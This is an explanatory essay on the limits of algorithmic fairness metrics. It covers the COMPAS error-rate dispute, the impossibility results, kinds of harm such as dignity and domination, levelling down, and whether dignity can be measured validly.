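# Harms of Algorithmic Systems That Metrics Miss, and What a Measured Absence of Disparity Can Show

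## What fairness metrics measure, and the two claims about what they miss

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score or classify people treat them justly. Lenders use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, employers use them to sort applicants, and courts use them to estimate which defendants will commit another crime. Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) defines the problem broadly, as performance or outcomes that are unjust, inaccurate or unequal because of race, gender or some other attribute. Most research has focused on the "unequal" part of this definition. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that comparing groups has become the dominant way to ask whether these systems do any harm.

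An auditor picks a quantity, computes it separately for each group, and compares the results. A formula for this comparison is a fairness metric, and a measured difference between groups is a disparity. In the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) reduce the dozens of metrics that researchers have proposed to essentially three. The first compares how often the system selects people from each group, the second how often it makes mistakes about them, and the third how often the predicted event happens among people from each group who have the same score. All three can be computed knowing only each person's group, the prediction made about them, and what happened afterwards.

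### The COMPAS figures

These metrics became famous through the case of COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method and gives the counts. The reporters treated scores of 5 or more, the medium and high bands, as "higher risk" and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

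| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool flags, regardless of what those people went on to do. It is (1,369 + 805) / 3,696, or 58.8%, for Black defendants and 34.8% for white defendants.

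The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who do not have the property the system looks for. Here that property is rearrest, so the calculation leaves out everyone who was rearrested. Of the remaining defendants, the tool flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (44.8%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%), the widely reported "45% and 23%". This rate is relevant to a defendant who wants to know how likely the tool is to mark them as a risk even if they stay out of trouble. The tool made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving a low score to 48% of those who were rearrested, compared with 28% of rearrested Black defendants.

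Calibration reverses the calculation and starts from the score. A score is calibrated across groups if the people who receive it reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. A judge would want to know this, because it determines whether a 7 means the same thing for defendants from different groups. A quick, rough check uses only two labels. Among defendants flagged as higher risk, 63.0% of Black and 59.1% of white defendants were rearrested; among those with low scores, 35.0% of Black and 28.8% of white defendants were. Chouldechova (2017) checked each score separately in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found COMPAS approximately well calibrated.

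So for the same 6,150 people, the gap is 24 percentage points in selection rates, 21 points in false positive rates, and about 4 points in how often a higher-risk label proves correct. These figures differ because they measure different things, not because any of them is miscalculated.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion because a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. This property is called predictive parity, and it is closely related to calibration but considers only people above the cutoff. Other critics, as Chouldechova recounts, argued from calibration itself. The dispute did not depend on where ProPublica set the cutoff. When the reporters counted only the high band as a positive prediction, Black defendants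 were three times as likely as white defendants to receive it falsely.

When police rearrest one group more often than another (here 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants), a flag that is equally reliable in both groups and catches the same share of the people who are rearrested must apply to a larger share of the group with the higher rate. A larger share of that group is then flagged by mistake. Because a smaller share of the group also avoids rearrest, its false positive rate is higher.

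Chouldechova puts this in one line. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV for the share of flagged people who do, and FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a hypothetical tool is right about 60% of the people it flags and misses 35% of reoffenders in both groups, then with *p* at 51% in one group and 39% in the other, its false positive rates are 45% and 28%. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear even if the tool's flags were equally reliable in both groups and it missed the same share of reoffenders in each.

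Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores in general. Calibration and balanced errors can both hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of people who truly have the property. The theorem applies to scores from any source, including human judgment, and requiring only approximate equality does not avoid the conflict.

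The theorem shows that somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. That choice can't be derived from the mathematics, so the theorem doesn't clear COMPAS. How unfair an inequality is depends a good deal on what a flag leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a tool with more false positives among Black inmates. The same error rates seem unfair to them if a flag means staying in prison, and much less unfair if it means an offer of helpful services.

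Narayanan (2022), in the public lecture *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, attributes this number's influence to the fact that it quantified an experience people had previously only described. Critics had said for years that risk tools harmed Black defendants most, and ProPublica added data to that criticism.

### Constructs and proxies

A weakness of the table is that it counts rearrests, which mattered in the dispute only as a proxy for reoffending. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score's target as a new *offence* within two years. Researchers cannot observe most offences, and the county's records were of arrests.

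A construct is something we want to know about but cannot observe directly, such as reoffending. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for it, such as arrest. A metric computed from the proxy can hide the gap between the two. Suppose that police arrest Black residents for conduct they would overlook in white residents. If the tool flags a Black defendant and police then arrest him for such conduct, he is counted in the top row of the table as a correct prediction. If police had not arrested him, he would have been counted as a false positive. The biased arrest makes the tool look better and raises the Black base rate.

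Credit scoring also relies on a proxy. Lenders speak of predicting default, but Barocas and colleagues point out that "default" has no single definition. The US Federal Reserve data they analyse instead record whether a person fell 90 days behind on an account or acquired certain other black marks, which is a reasonable proxy for default.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought social scientists' vocabulary for this problem into computing, including the term construct validity, which is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to measure. Fairness is a construct, and it is hard to define. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats unfairness as a vague idea that researchers must define before they can build an instrument to measure it. An auditor who reports a false positive gap has already partly defined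 unfairness, whether or not they state the definition in the audit.

### Kinds of harm

Everything so far concerns decisions about individual people, such as whether to detain someone or grant them a loan. These decisions can cause allocative harm, which is harm done by withholding a good or an opportunity. Researchers usually contrast it with representational harm, which is done by depicting a group as inferior, stereotyping it or leaving it out. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) and *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) trace both terms to a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

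Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction that year in a keynote at a large machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo (2017), one of her examples was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. The software refused nobody a job or a loan, but she argued that such labelling does harm whether or not anyone also loses a resource.

The two kinds of harm can overlap. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to bring up a result about an arrest record. That is a stereotype, and it may also keep someone from getting a job when an employer searches for an applicant's name. Sweeney established the pattern by comparing a rate across groups, so metrics can detect at least some representational harm, although researchers usually count the system's behaviour. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using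 Speech Act Theory* (2025) separates that behaviour from its effects in the world and reserves the word "harm" for the effects.

Dignitary harm is treating a person as having less worth than others, or as a thing to be processed. Domination is being subject to a power that can interfere in one's life at will and doesn't have to answer for it. It is the gravest form of losing power over one's own life. A welfare claimant who can't find out why a computer stopped her payments, and has nobody to appeal to, may suffer both, in addition to the allocative harm of losing the money.

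The fullest attempt to put such harms in order is that of Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They gathered 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, coded every description of harm, and sorted the results into five families:

- Representational harms, where a system reinforces the subordination of social groups.
- Allocative harms, where it withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups.
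- Quality-of-service harms, where it fails disproportionately for some groups, as when speech recognition makes nearly twice as many word errors for Black speakers as for white ones.
- Interpersonal harms, where it damages relations between people or communities, or a person's sense of self and agency.
- Societal harms, such as disinformation, eroded democratic institutions and environmental damage.

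Dignity and power both fall under interpersonal harms. Loss of agency has its own heading there, which covers people who must use a system to obtain housing or other basic services and have little say in its design. Dignity loss appears lower down, as one of several emotional harms. This placement is odd because a person can be treated as a thing without feeling any particular emotion.

Shelby and colleagues report strong agreement in the literature on what representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms are, but the interpersonal and societal families took shape only as the team worked through its material. The three settled families are the ones defined by what happens to some social groups and not others, which gives a fairness metric something to compare. Dignity and power fall under the two less settled families. This does not mean they matter less or occur less often, because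 a review of computing papers covers only what computing researchers have written about, and the team warns that it left out the work of community advocates.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

People who distrust fairness metrics tend to say that the metrics "miss" things. That complaint contains two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that some harms are not disparities, but consist in denying a person what she is owed, however the system treats everyone else. Philosophers call this a non-comparative wrong, as opposed to the comparative wrong of treating one person or group worse than another. If such harms exist, a metric that subtracts one group's rate from another's will miss them when they affect all groups equally. For example, COMPAS might have been unjust even if ProPublica had found no racial gap.

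The second claim is that a measured gap of zero does not establish fairness even for the quantity measured. The study may have included too few people to detect a real difference (low statistical power), the proxy may have been poor, or equal totals may hide unequal treatment. Barocas and colleagues hold that none of the standard criteria is enough to support a conclusive claim of fairness, and that a system can satisfy one while being blatantly unfair.

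Claim one can hold where claim two does not apply. Narayanan describes hiring software that assesses applicants on recorded video answers or on a game in which they pump up a virtual balloon. He argues that this demeans applicants, even if it produces no disparity by race or gender, because their prospects come to depend on performing for a robot and guessing which tricks will work. He adds that employers use these tools mostly on low-paid retail and call-centre workers, so his example also involves another kind of inequality. But suppose every applicant for every job, executives included, had to go through the same procedure, and a flawless audit of all of them found no difference between groups in any rate. That result would be good evidence that the software favours no group, but if Narayanan is right, the procedure would still demean every applicant.

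Claim two can hold even when nobody has a non-comparative complaint. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. If each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the company hires ten from each, the hiring rate is 10% in both. The measured gap is zero, and a larger sample would not change it. But if nine of the ten hires are qualified in the first group and five in the second, a qualified applicant has an 18% chance of a job in the first group and a 10% chance in the second. A year later, the second group's hires will also have the worse track record. This wrong is entirely a disparity, and an auditor would have found it by comparing the hiring rates of qualified applicants.

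## Philosophical arguments: dignity, power and what each person is owed

The claim that some harms are not disparities assumes that some wrongs are non-comparative, meaning that they do not depend on how other people are treated. The philosopher Joel Feinberg divided justice into comparative and non-comparative kinds in 1974, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman applied this division to American equality law. She found both conceptions in the law, and found that they were confused with each other in some controversies. A review in the online journal Jotwell notes that her article describes the two conceptions without defending either.

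### Comparative and non-comparative wrongs

The two kinds of wrong call for different remedies. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* (Simons, 2016) illustrates this with two sentencing cases. In the first, a judge who may choose any sentence from five to ten years gives five to one offender and ten to another who played the same part in the same crime. Raising the lower sentence, lowering the higher one or setting both somewhere in between would remove the inequality. In the second, the law entitles an offender to a five-year sentence, but the judge imposes seven. Only reducing his sentence to five years would correct this. Giving seven years to everyone else in his position would remove the disparity but leave him as badly treated as before.

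Simons nonetheless thinks that discrimination is always comparative. On his view, a white applicant who says that a university should have ignored his race is really complaining that it preferred somebody else, and without that disadvantage he would have no complaint. Hellman (2016), in *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, replies that Simons has confused how a complaint arises with what makes the treatment wrong. The comparison may be the only reason the applicant noticed, but for Hellman the wrong is comparative only if we have to look at how others were treated to judge how he was treated.

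This dispute has limited bearing on claim one, because Simons accepts that non-comparative rights exist and objects only to calling their violation discrimination. He also describes a tax authority that requires Black taxpayers to file on 1 April and white taxpayers on 15 April, and swaps the dates every year. Over any two consecutive years neither group does worse, yet the policy is troubling. Simons traces the unease to the country's history of racial inequality, which is a comparative matter. A policy that shows no gap can therefore still be wrong for comparative reasons, so we should be cautious about classing such wrongs as non-comparative. Knight, in *The Injustice of Discrimination*, argues that neither comparative nor absolute disadvantage explains every case of unjust discrimination, and suggests combining the two.

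### COMPAS without a racial gap

Narayanan asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. His question suggests the following argument:

1. Suppose that COMPAS flagged Black and white defendants at the same rates and with the same error rates, and that courts detained the people it flagged.
2. The state owes it to every person not to lock her up for a crime she has not committed.
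3. A fairness metric reports only differences between groups.
4. So fairness metrics would show nothing wrong with a system that wrongs everyone it detains.

The argument is valid, and nearly all the disagreement is about what the state owes people. Narayanan calls the legitimacy of "precrime" an important debate but does not take a side. He says detention for predicted crime is *arguably* unjust because it undermines the state's commitment to treating people as responsible agents. On this view, a defendant can still decide whether to offend, and a court that detains her based on a forecast treats that decision as already made.

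On the other side, judges detained people they thought dangerous long before they had software to assess risk, and in 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that allowed it. A defender of the practice might also point to quarantine, in which the state confines people who have done nothing wrong. I think that analogy is limited, because people judged dangerous can still choose not to commit a crime, while nobody can choose to stop being infectious.

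Someone who accepts preventive detention in principle could still object to a version of COMPAS with no racial gap. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. In Broward County, 38% of the Black and white defendants whom COMPAS flagged as higher risk had no new arrest within two years. This objection rests on numbers but doesn't compare racial groups. Claim one is therefore narrower than the claim that nobody can measure such harms. A metric that subtracts one group's rate from another's leaves out how high both rates are, but other figures can provide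 that information.

One reply is that fairness metrics were never meant to cover all of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars use "fairness" only for comparative complaints and "justice" for the rest. American constitutional law similarly separates equal protection, which mostly concerns whether the state treats a person as well as it treats others, from due process, which concerns whether it treats that person as it should. If we reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints, claim one becomes true almost by definition.

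The reply is correct about the metrics, but it doesn't address how people use them. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. A client who treats a passed bias audit as general approval of the product is relying on the metric for something it was never meant to do.

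### The demeaning hiring test

Narayanan's hiring example, in which applicants record video answers or inflate a virtual balloon, relies on two premises that the detention case does not. The first is that the assessment has no real connection to the job, and the second is that making someone's prospects depend on such an assessment demeans her.

There is some evidence that scores from video-analysis hiring tools are not connected to job skills. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested one such tool, Retorio, by digitally altering a recording. The same applicant giving the same answers scored much higher with a bookshelf in the background or with glasses added. The test covered only one product, but Narayanan says we should expect this result from software trained on data with no real information about job skills.

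It is harder to say why this demeans anyone, but the reason can't be arbitrariness alone. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue, in work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an arbitrary criterion is not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when it shuts a person out of important opportunities everywhere, for example because all lenders use the same tool. An openly announced lottery for jobs would be more arbitrary than Retorio, but it would hardly demean applicants, because they wouldn't have to perform and no one would pretend to judge them.

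It can't be automation alone either. A machine-scored typing test for a typist seems unobjectionable, and a human recruiter swayed by a bookshelf is no better than the software. Human decision-makers demean people too, and Narayanan concedes that traditional interviews are not very effective. The remaining explanation seems to be that the employer makes applicants perform and then judges their personalities without caring whether the judgment is true. Narayanan hypothesizes that employers who buy these tools don't care whether they work. A person could treat applicants this way too, but software makes it much cheaper to do to thousands of people.

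If this is right, using an accurate automated test may show applicants more respect than using an arbitrary human one, because they are at least rejected for a reason. Automation may also restrain prejudice. In a study by Alex Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores were more likely to override a recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. These points refute the view that automated judgment is always degrading, but they don't justify using a tool that nobody has shown to work.

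### What dignity requires

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman argues that to demean someone is to express that she is less worthy of concern and respect than others, while having power over her. What an action expresses depends on context and convention, so an employer can demean applicants without intending to, and whether applicants feel demeaned doesn't settle whether they were. A critic might ask why a person has a claim against treatment that infringes no other right and that nobody in her society regards as demeaning.

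Claim one faces a different difficulty, because Hellman's theory is about drawing distinctions between people, and "less worthy than others" is a comparison. If every applicant for every job, including executives, had to inflate the balloon, it is hard to see whom the employer would be ranking below whom. The theory fits actual hiring much better, because call-centre workers face these tests and the engineers who build them rarely do. An audit by race and gender could miss that insult, which a comparison between occupations would reveal.

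The Kantian account better explains how a system could wrong people even when it treats everyone the same. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends in themselves. Every employer uses workers as a means to something, so the duty forbids only using them without regard for their own purposes and reasons. An employer who gives applicants no reasons and no chance to respond can be accused of this even if he treats them all the same way. But the duty is vague. People who take a multiple-choice driving theory test on a machine also get no hearing, and few would call that a violation of dignity. Presumably it matters that candidates know what the test is for and can contest a mistake, which other automated procedures could also allow.

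Some philosophers doubt that this is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Eggert argues that machines lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. That seems a good reason to keep a person responsible for a decision, but it is a weaker reason to have a person make every decision, since the people who deploy a machine still have duties to the people it assesses.

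A more familiar complaint is that algorithms judge people as members of a group when they have a right to be judged as individuals. People can't want a right that broad, because all judgment generalises. A judge who releases a defendant because she has a steady job is relying on how other people with steady jobs have behaved. More facts about her would make the comparison group smaller but wouldn't remove it. People also readily accept generalisations when race is not involved. Simons mentions minimum ages for driving and the use of test scores in admissions. Sometimes ignoring individual differences even seems the fair thing to do, as when airport staff screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose less risk.

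Benjamin Eidelson defends a more modest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. A decision-maker may use statistics, even about race or sex, but must also consider how the particular person has exercised her autonomy. A defendant would then have grounds to object to a score that counted her neighbourhood but left out her own choices. Even so, this version may not support claim one. Simons argues that a right to individual treatment is comparative after all, because it is a claim to be treated differently from other people in the same category.

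### Power without a bad outcome

Arguments from power don't require the system to insult anyone, or even to make a mistake:

1. It wrongs a person to hold power over her that one can use at will and need not answer for.
2. An agency or company can hold such power over everyone its system scores.
3. A fairness metric compares the people whom the system scores with one another, and never with whoever runs it.
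4. So a fairness metric can show no gap while everyone in the data suffers this wrong.

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the idea that such power, which he calls domination, is wrong even when nobody uses it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because everything he does depends on the master's goodwill. A welfare claimant whose payments always arrive on time may be in a milder version of this position if the agency could stop them without giving a reason. An auditor would find no bad outcome to count, for her or for any group.

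In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued for relational equality, the view that egalitarians should focus less on compensating people for bad luck and more on ending oppression and creating a society in which people relate as equals. Moreau applies a similar idea to discrimination in *Discrimination and Subordination*. She thinks discrimination is wrong when it unjustly subordinates some people to others, as the Jim Crow segregation laws did.

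These theories are comparative, since a person can only be subordinate to someone else. But they compare the standing of people above and below each other, which may not show up in error rates. "Non-comparative" is therefore too narrow a label for the harms in claim one, because some wrongs consist in a relation between people and a metric still misses them by comparing the wrong people.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who design and run algorithmic systems exercise power by shaping what others can do. In his view, justifying that power requires showing that it serves good ends, that they exercise it appropriately, and that they are the right people to have it. A platform might moderate speech accurately and even-handedly and still have no proper authority to decide what millions of people may say.

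Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, draws instead on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who used "domination" more broadly than Pettit does, to cover conditions that keep people from helping to set the rules they live under. Naudts's examples include delivery drivers managed by automated systems that they can neither inspect nor influence. He also points out that even when a system satisfies a fairness metric, it equalises one good at one moment, among the people who were in a position to apply for it.

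The main objection is that none of this is unique to algorithms. A caseworker with wide discretion can dominate claimants as thoroughly as any program, and claimants might be dominated less under a published rule that a computer applies to everyone. I find this persuasive but incomplete, because automation moves power from the caseworker to whoever writes the rule. Claimants gain only if they can find out what the rule is, challenge how the agency applies it, and hold its author to account. They may also lose the benefit of a caseworker's judgment. Narayanan observes that officials without discretion seem cold and even cruel, because no policy anticipates every situation.

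### Hoffmann's "Where fairness fails"

*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) is also mainly about hierarchy, but it starts from American antidiscrimination law. Hoffmann argues that work on algorithmic fairness has inherited several of that law's weaknesses, including too much focus on finding someone or something to blame. Courts required victims to trace their disadvantage to a blameworthy individual, so the law could not address wider social causes. Researchers now look for "bad data" or a "bad algorithm", and treat problems they can't trace to either as someone else's responsibility.

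Another weakness is considering race and sex one at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that courts compared Black women's claims with the experience of Black men or white women, and so failed to recognise discrimination against Black women in particular. Finally, Hoffmann objects to an "inordinate focus on a limited set of goods", meaning rights, opportunities and resources.

Only the last of these bears directly on claim one. If the list of goods is too short, a perfectly equal distribution of jobs and loans could still leave out things like dignity. A Columbia University abstract for a talk by Hoffmann mentions dignitary harms among those that critics say fairness approaches fail to address. An auditor can partly deal with Crenshaw's problem by computing separate rates for Black women. Hidden social causes make group comparisons harder to interpret, but they don't show that some harms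 aren't group differences.

Hoffmann's larger complaint is that fairness work does not challenge the hierarchy that makes some people advantaged and others disadvantaged. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, takes up her criticisms and objects to judging a decision procedure in isolation from that hierarchy. Both are mostly concerned with injustice between groups, so their work gives stronger support to the claim that metrics are a narrow tool for studying inequality than to the claim that some wrongs are unrelated to inequality.

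### The mulching satire

The best-known attack on fairness audits is a satire, *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019). Its narrators are researchers helping a fictional company that grinds elderly people into food. The company's algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social connections, a computer-vision system picks out those who look over 60, and drones collect them. The narrators set out to make the system fair, accountable and transparent, in line with the principles of a large research community.

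They start with fairness, and find that the system selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but far smaller shares of the other 29 combinations of race and gender, as low as 0.7% in one. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, chiefly women, transgender people and people of colour. The rates now run from 41.2% to 56.9%, and the narrators declare the results far fairer. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, but the rate for every other group has risen, which lifts the simple average across the 30 groups from 9% to about 50%.

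For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and a dissatisfied customer can speak to a human operator. Relatives can appeal for 30 days afterwards, and if they succeed, the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, such as the number of birthday cards received, and the public can try out the model on a website.

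The satire serves as a counterexample to the claim that fairness, accountability and transparency are enough to make a system ethical. The improved mulching system has all three and is still mass murder.

A defender could say that the example is rigged, because the narrators define accountability as being answerable to the people subject to the system, and ten seconds with a drone doesn't meet that definition. People who could hold this company to account would close it down. I think that is a reasonable defence of accountability, but not of fairness metrics, since no adjustment of group rates would make the killing acceptable.

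One could also object that the narrators checked race and gender but not age, and that comparing people over and under 60 would have exposed the system at once. But if the company dropped its criteria and chose victims by lot from the whole population, any gaps between groups would be due to chance, and the victims would still clearly suffer a non-comparative wrong.

The satire shows that a system can pass such an audit and still be unethical. It does not show that audits are useless, that a fair system is no better than an unfair one, or which real systems are wrong in principle. The example works because everybody already agrees that murder is wrong. There is no such agreement about pretrial detention or video interviews, so we still need the arguments about dignity and power to judge them.

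In *Slurry-as-a-Service*, Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) revive the joke for language models. Their target is pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models reflect the differing values of different communities. The fictional product matches each community's preferred rate of mulching for each group to within four percentage points, and receives a safety certificate. They say in a footnote that they don't consider all alignment work evil. They argue that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it lets harmful systems go ahead.

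### Levelling down

The mulching audit also illustrates levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without making anyone better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this happens in serious work too. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The figures below are invented to show the steps and assume 100 future cancer patients in each group.

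| | Black patients caught | White patients caught | Gap | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60 | 80 | 20 points | 140 |
| Flag more Black patients | 70 | 80 | 10 points | 150 |
| Also flag fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 points | 140 |

In the second row, the hospital has relabelled some borderline Black patients as high risk. This catches ten more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Suppose relabelling more Black patients would produce more false alarms than the hospital can accept. The hospital can still close the gap by relabelling borderline white patients as low risk. Ten more white patients then go undiagnosed and no Black patient benefits, but the system gets a perfect score on a metric that compares detection rates.

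A fairness method can lower the better-off group's results without anyone intending it. Developers typically look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness constraint, and changing the predictions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least. Often that means moving borderline cases up in one group and down in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the software narrowed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's results. They acknowledge that those runs alone don't establish whether the losses were avoidable. They also cite a study of computer vision by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced average detection rates for every group.

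Philosophers have long used such cases against strict egalitarianism, the view that equality is the only thing that matters in distributing goods. A strict egalitarian would have to consider it an improvement to abolish public housing if that left everyone equally without it. Few people are strict egalitarians, and most egalitarians also care how well off people are. But Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that a developer who judges fairness only by the size of a gap acts like a strict egalitarian by default.

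The objection to levelling down supports part of claim one. The third system has no disparity, so the explanation of what is wrong with it has to be about what happens to the ten white patients. That explanation doesn't have to mention dignity or power, because someone who only wants fewer undiagnosed cancers would object just as strongly.

A fairly simple remedy for this part of the problem is to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of a maximum gap between groups, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. With a minimum of 70%, the original system fails and the other two pass. Because the groups' rates don't have to be equal, the hospital has no reason to give up the ten extra diagnoses.

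## Measurement theory: can dignity and power be put into numbers?

A hospital can set a minimum detection rate because it can count the cancers it catches. Setting a minimum for dignity, or a limit on domination, would require a way of counting those too, and many people doubt that there is one. When they say that such harms can't be measured, they may mean any of three things:

- Nobody has collected the numbers yet.
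- Any number would capture only part of the harm.
- There is no common scale on which to trade the harm against other goods, such as money or public safety.

Anyone can refute the claim about missing numbers by collecting some. A welfare agency could record how many claimants received a written reason when it stopped their payments, and how many reached an official who could restart the payments. If no agency keeps such records, that reflects agencies' priorities and is very weak evidence about whether dignity can be measured.

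Measures nearly always capture only part of a concept, whether it is dignity or something else. Income is a sensible proxy for socioeconomic status, but Jacobs and Wallach point out that it misclassifies an artist with a fortune and low earnings. Nobody concludes from this that socioeconomic status can't be measured. It would be more troubling if every indicator looked good despite an obvious wrong. Pettit's example of a slave with a kindly master comes close, since the slave suffers no interference and may have no complaints. But even there, one could detect the problem with a single yes-or-no question about whether the master could interfere if he wanted to. The example shows that measures of how people are faring can miss a wrong that measures of their legal position would detect.

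Philosophers call the lack of a common scale incommensurability, and Joseph Raz proposed a test for it. Suppose a woman can't say whether a month in jail or a robbery would be worse for her. If the two were equally bad, a slightly milder robbery should seem less bad to her than the month in jail. If she still can't say which is worse, then perhaps neither is worse and they aren't equal either, although she may simply be unsure. If people readily made trade-offs between such harms, and made the same ones when asked again in a different way, that would be evidence against incommensurability. Even a perfect measure of dignity wouldn't supply those trade-offs, because it wouldn't show how much a loss of dignity matters compared with other harms.

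### An imaginary dignity score

Suppose a welfare agency gives each of its offices a dignity score from 0 to 100. The score combines complaints per 1,000 claimants, the share of decisions that claimants appeal, and their questionnaire ratings of how respectfully the agency treated them. Fewer complaints, fewer appeals and higher ratings raise the score.

The agency should first check that the score is stable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes random error, which makes a measurement unreliable, from systematic error, which makes it invalid.

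Jacobs and Wallach illustrate unreliability with the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. If an office's dignity score jumped like that with no change in its staff or rules, the agency would have good reason to discard it.

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Content validity is the extent to which a measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else, and the dignity score has little of it. Suppose one office tells every claimant how to complain and receives 50 complaints per 1,000 people, while another has a phone line that nobody answers and receives five. The second office looks ten times better, although its claimants are less able to hold anyone accountable. Using appeals as a measure has the same defect. The questionnaire doesn't fix this, because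 an agency can demean people who don't feel demeaned. The agency could add facts about its own conduct, such as whether its letters give reasons. It would also have to say which account of dignity it was using. Under Hellman's, it would look for signs that it ranks claimants below other people, and under Kant's, for signs that it disregards their reasons.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. To check a satisfaction survey, for example, inspectors might sit in on interviews and rate the offices themselves. But agreement with a flawed measure is weak evidence. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to agree with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crime, and this agreement would hide the flaw the tools share. Similarly, a second satisfaction survey would provide little support for the first.

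The agency should also check that the score isn't measuring something else, a property Jacobs and Wallach call discriminant validity. Claimants who got their money probably give kinder ratings, so an office could raise its score by approving more claims without treating claimants more politely. Comparing ratings only among people whose claims failed would remove most of this effect.

Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts related facts that were not used to calculate it. If the score captures dignity, claimants at low-scoring offices should be more likely to give up on benefits they are legally entitled to. This test has the advantage of relying on what people do, but people also give up for other reasons, such as a long bus ride to the office.

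Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, so the system would cut her benefit. A manager who wants a better dignity score may find it easier to obstruct complaints than to treat claimants better.

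Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so these failures are reasons to improve the score but don't prove that dignity can't be measured.

### Dignity scales and the values inside them

Medicine already has a more careful instrument, the Patient Dignity Inventory, which the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Max Chochinov and colleagues published in 2008. It lists 25 problems that patients near the end of life rate from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem). These include needing help with washing and dressing, feeling like a burden, and a lack of respect from others. In a study of 253 patients in palliative care, the questionnaire was internally consistent, and patients gave similar answers when they repeated it.

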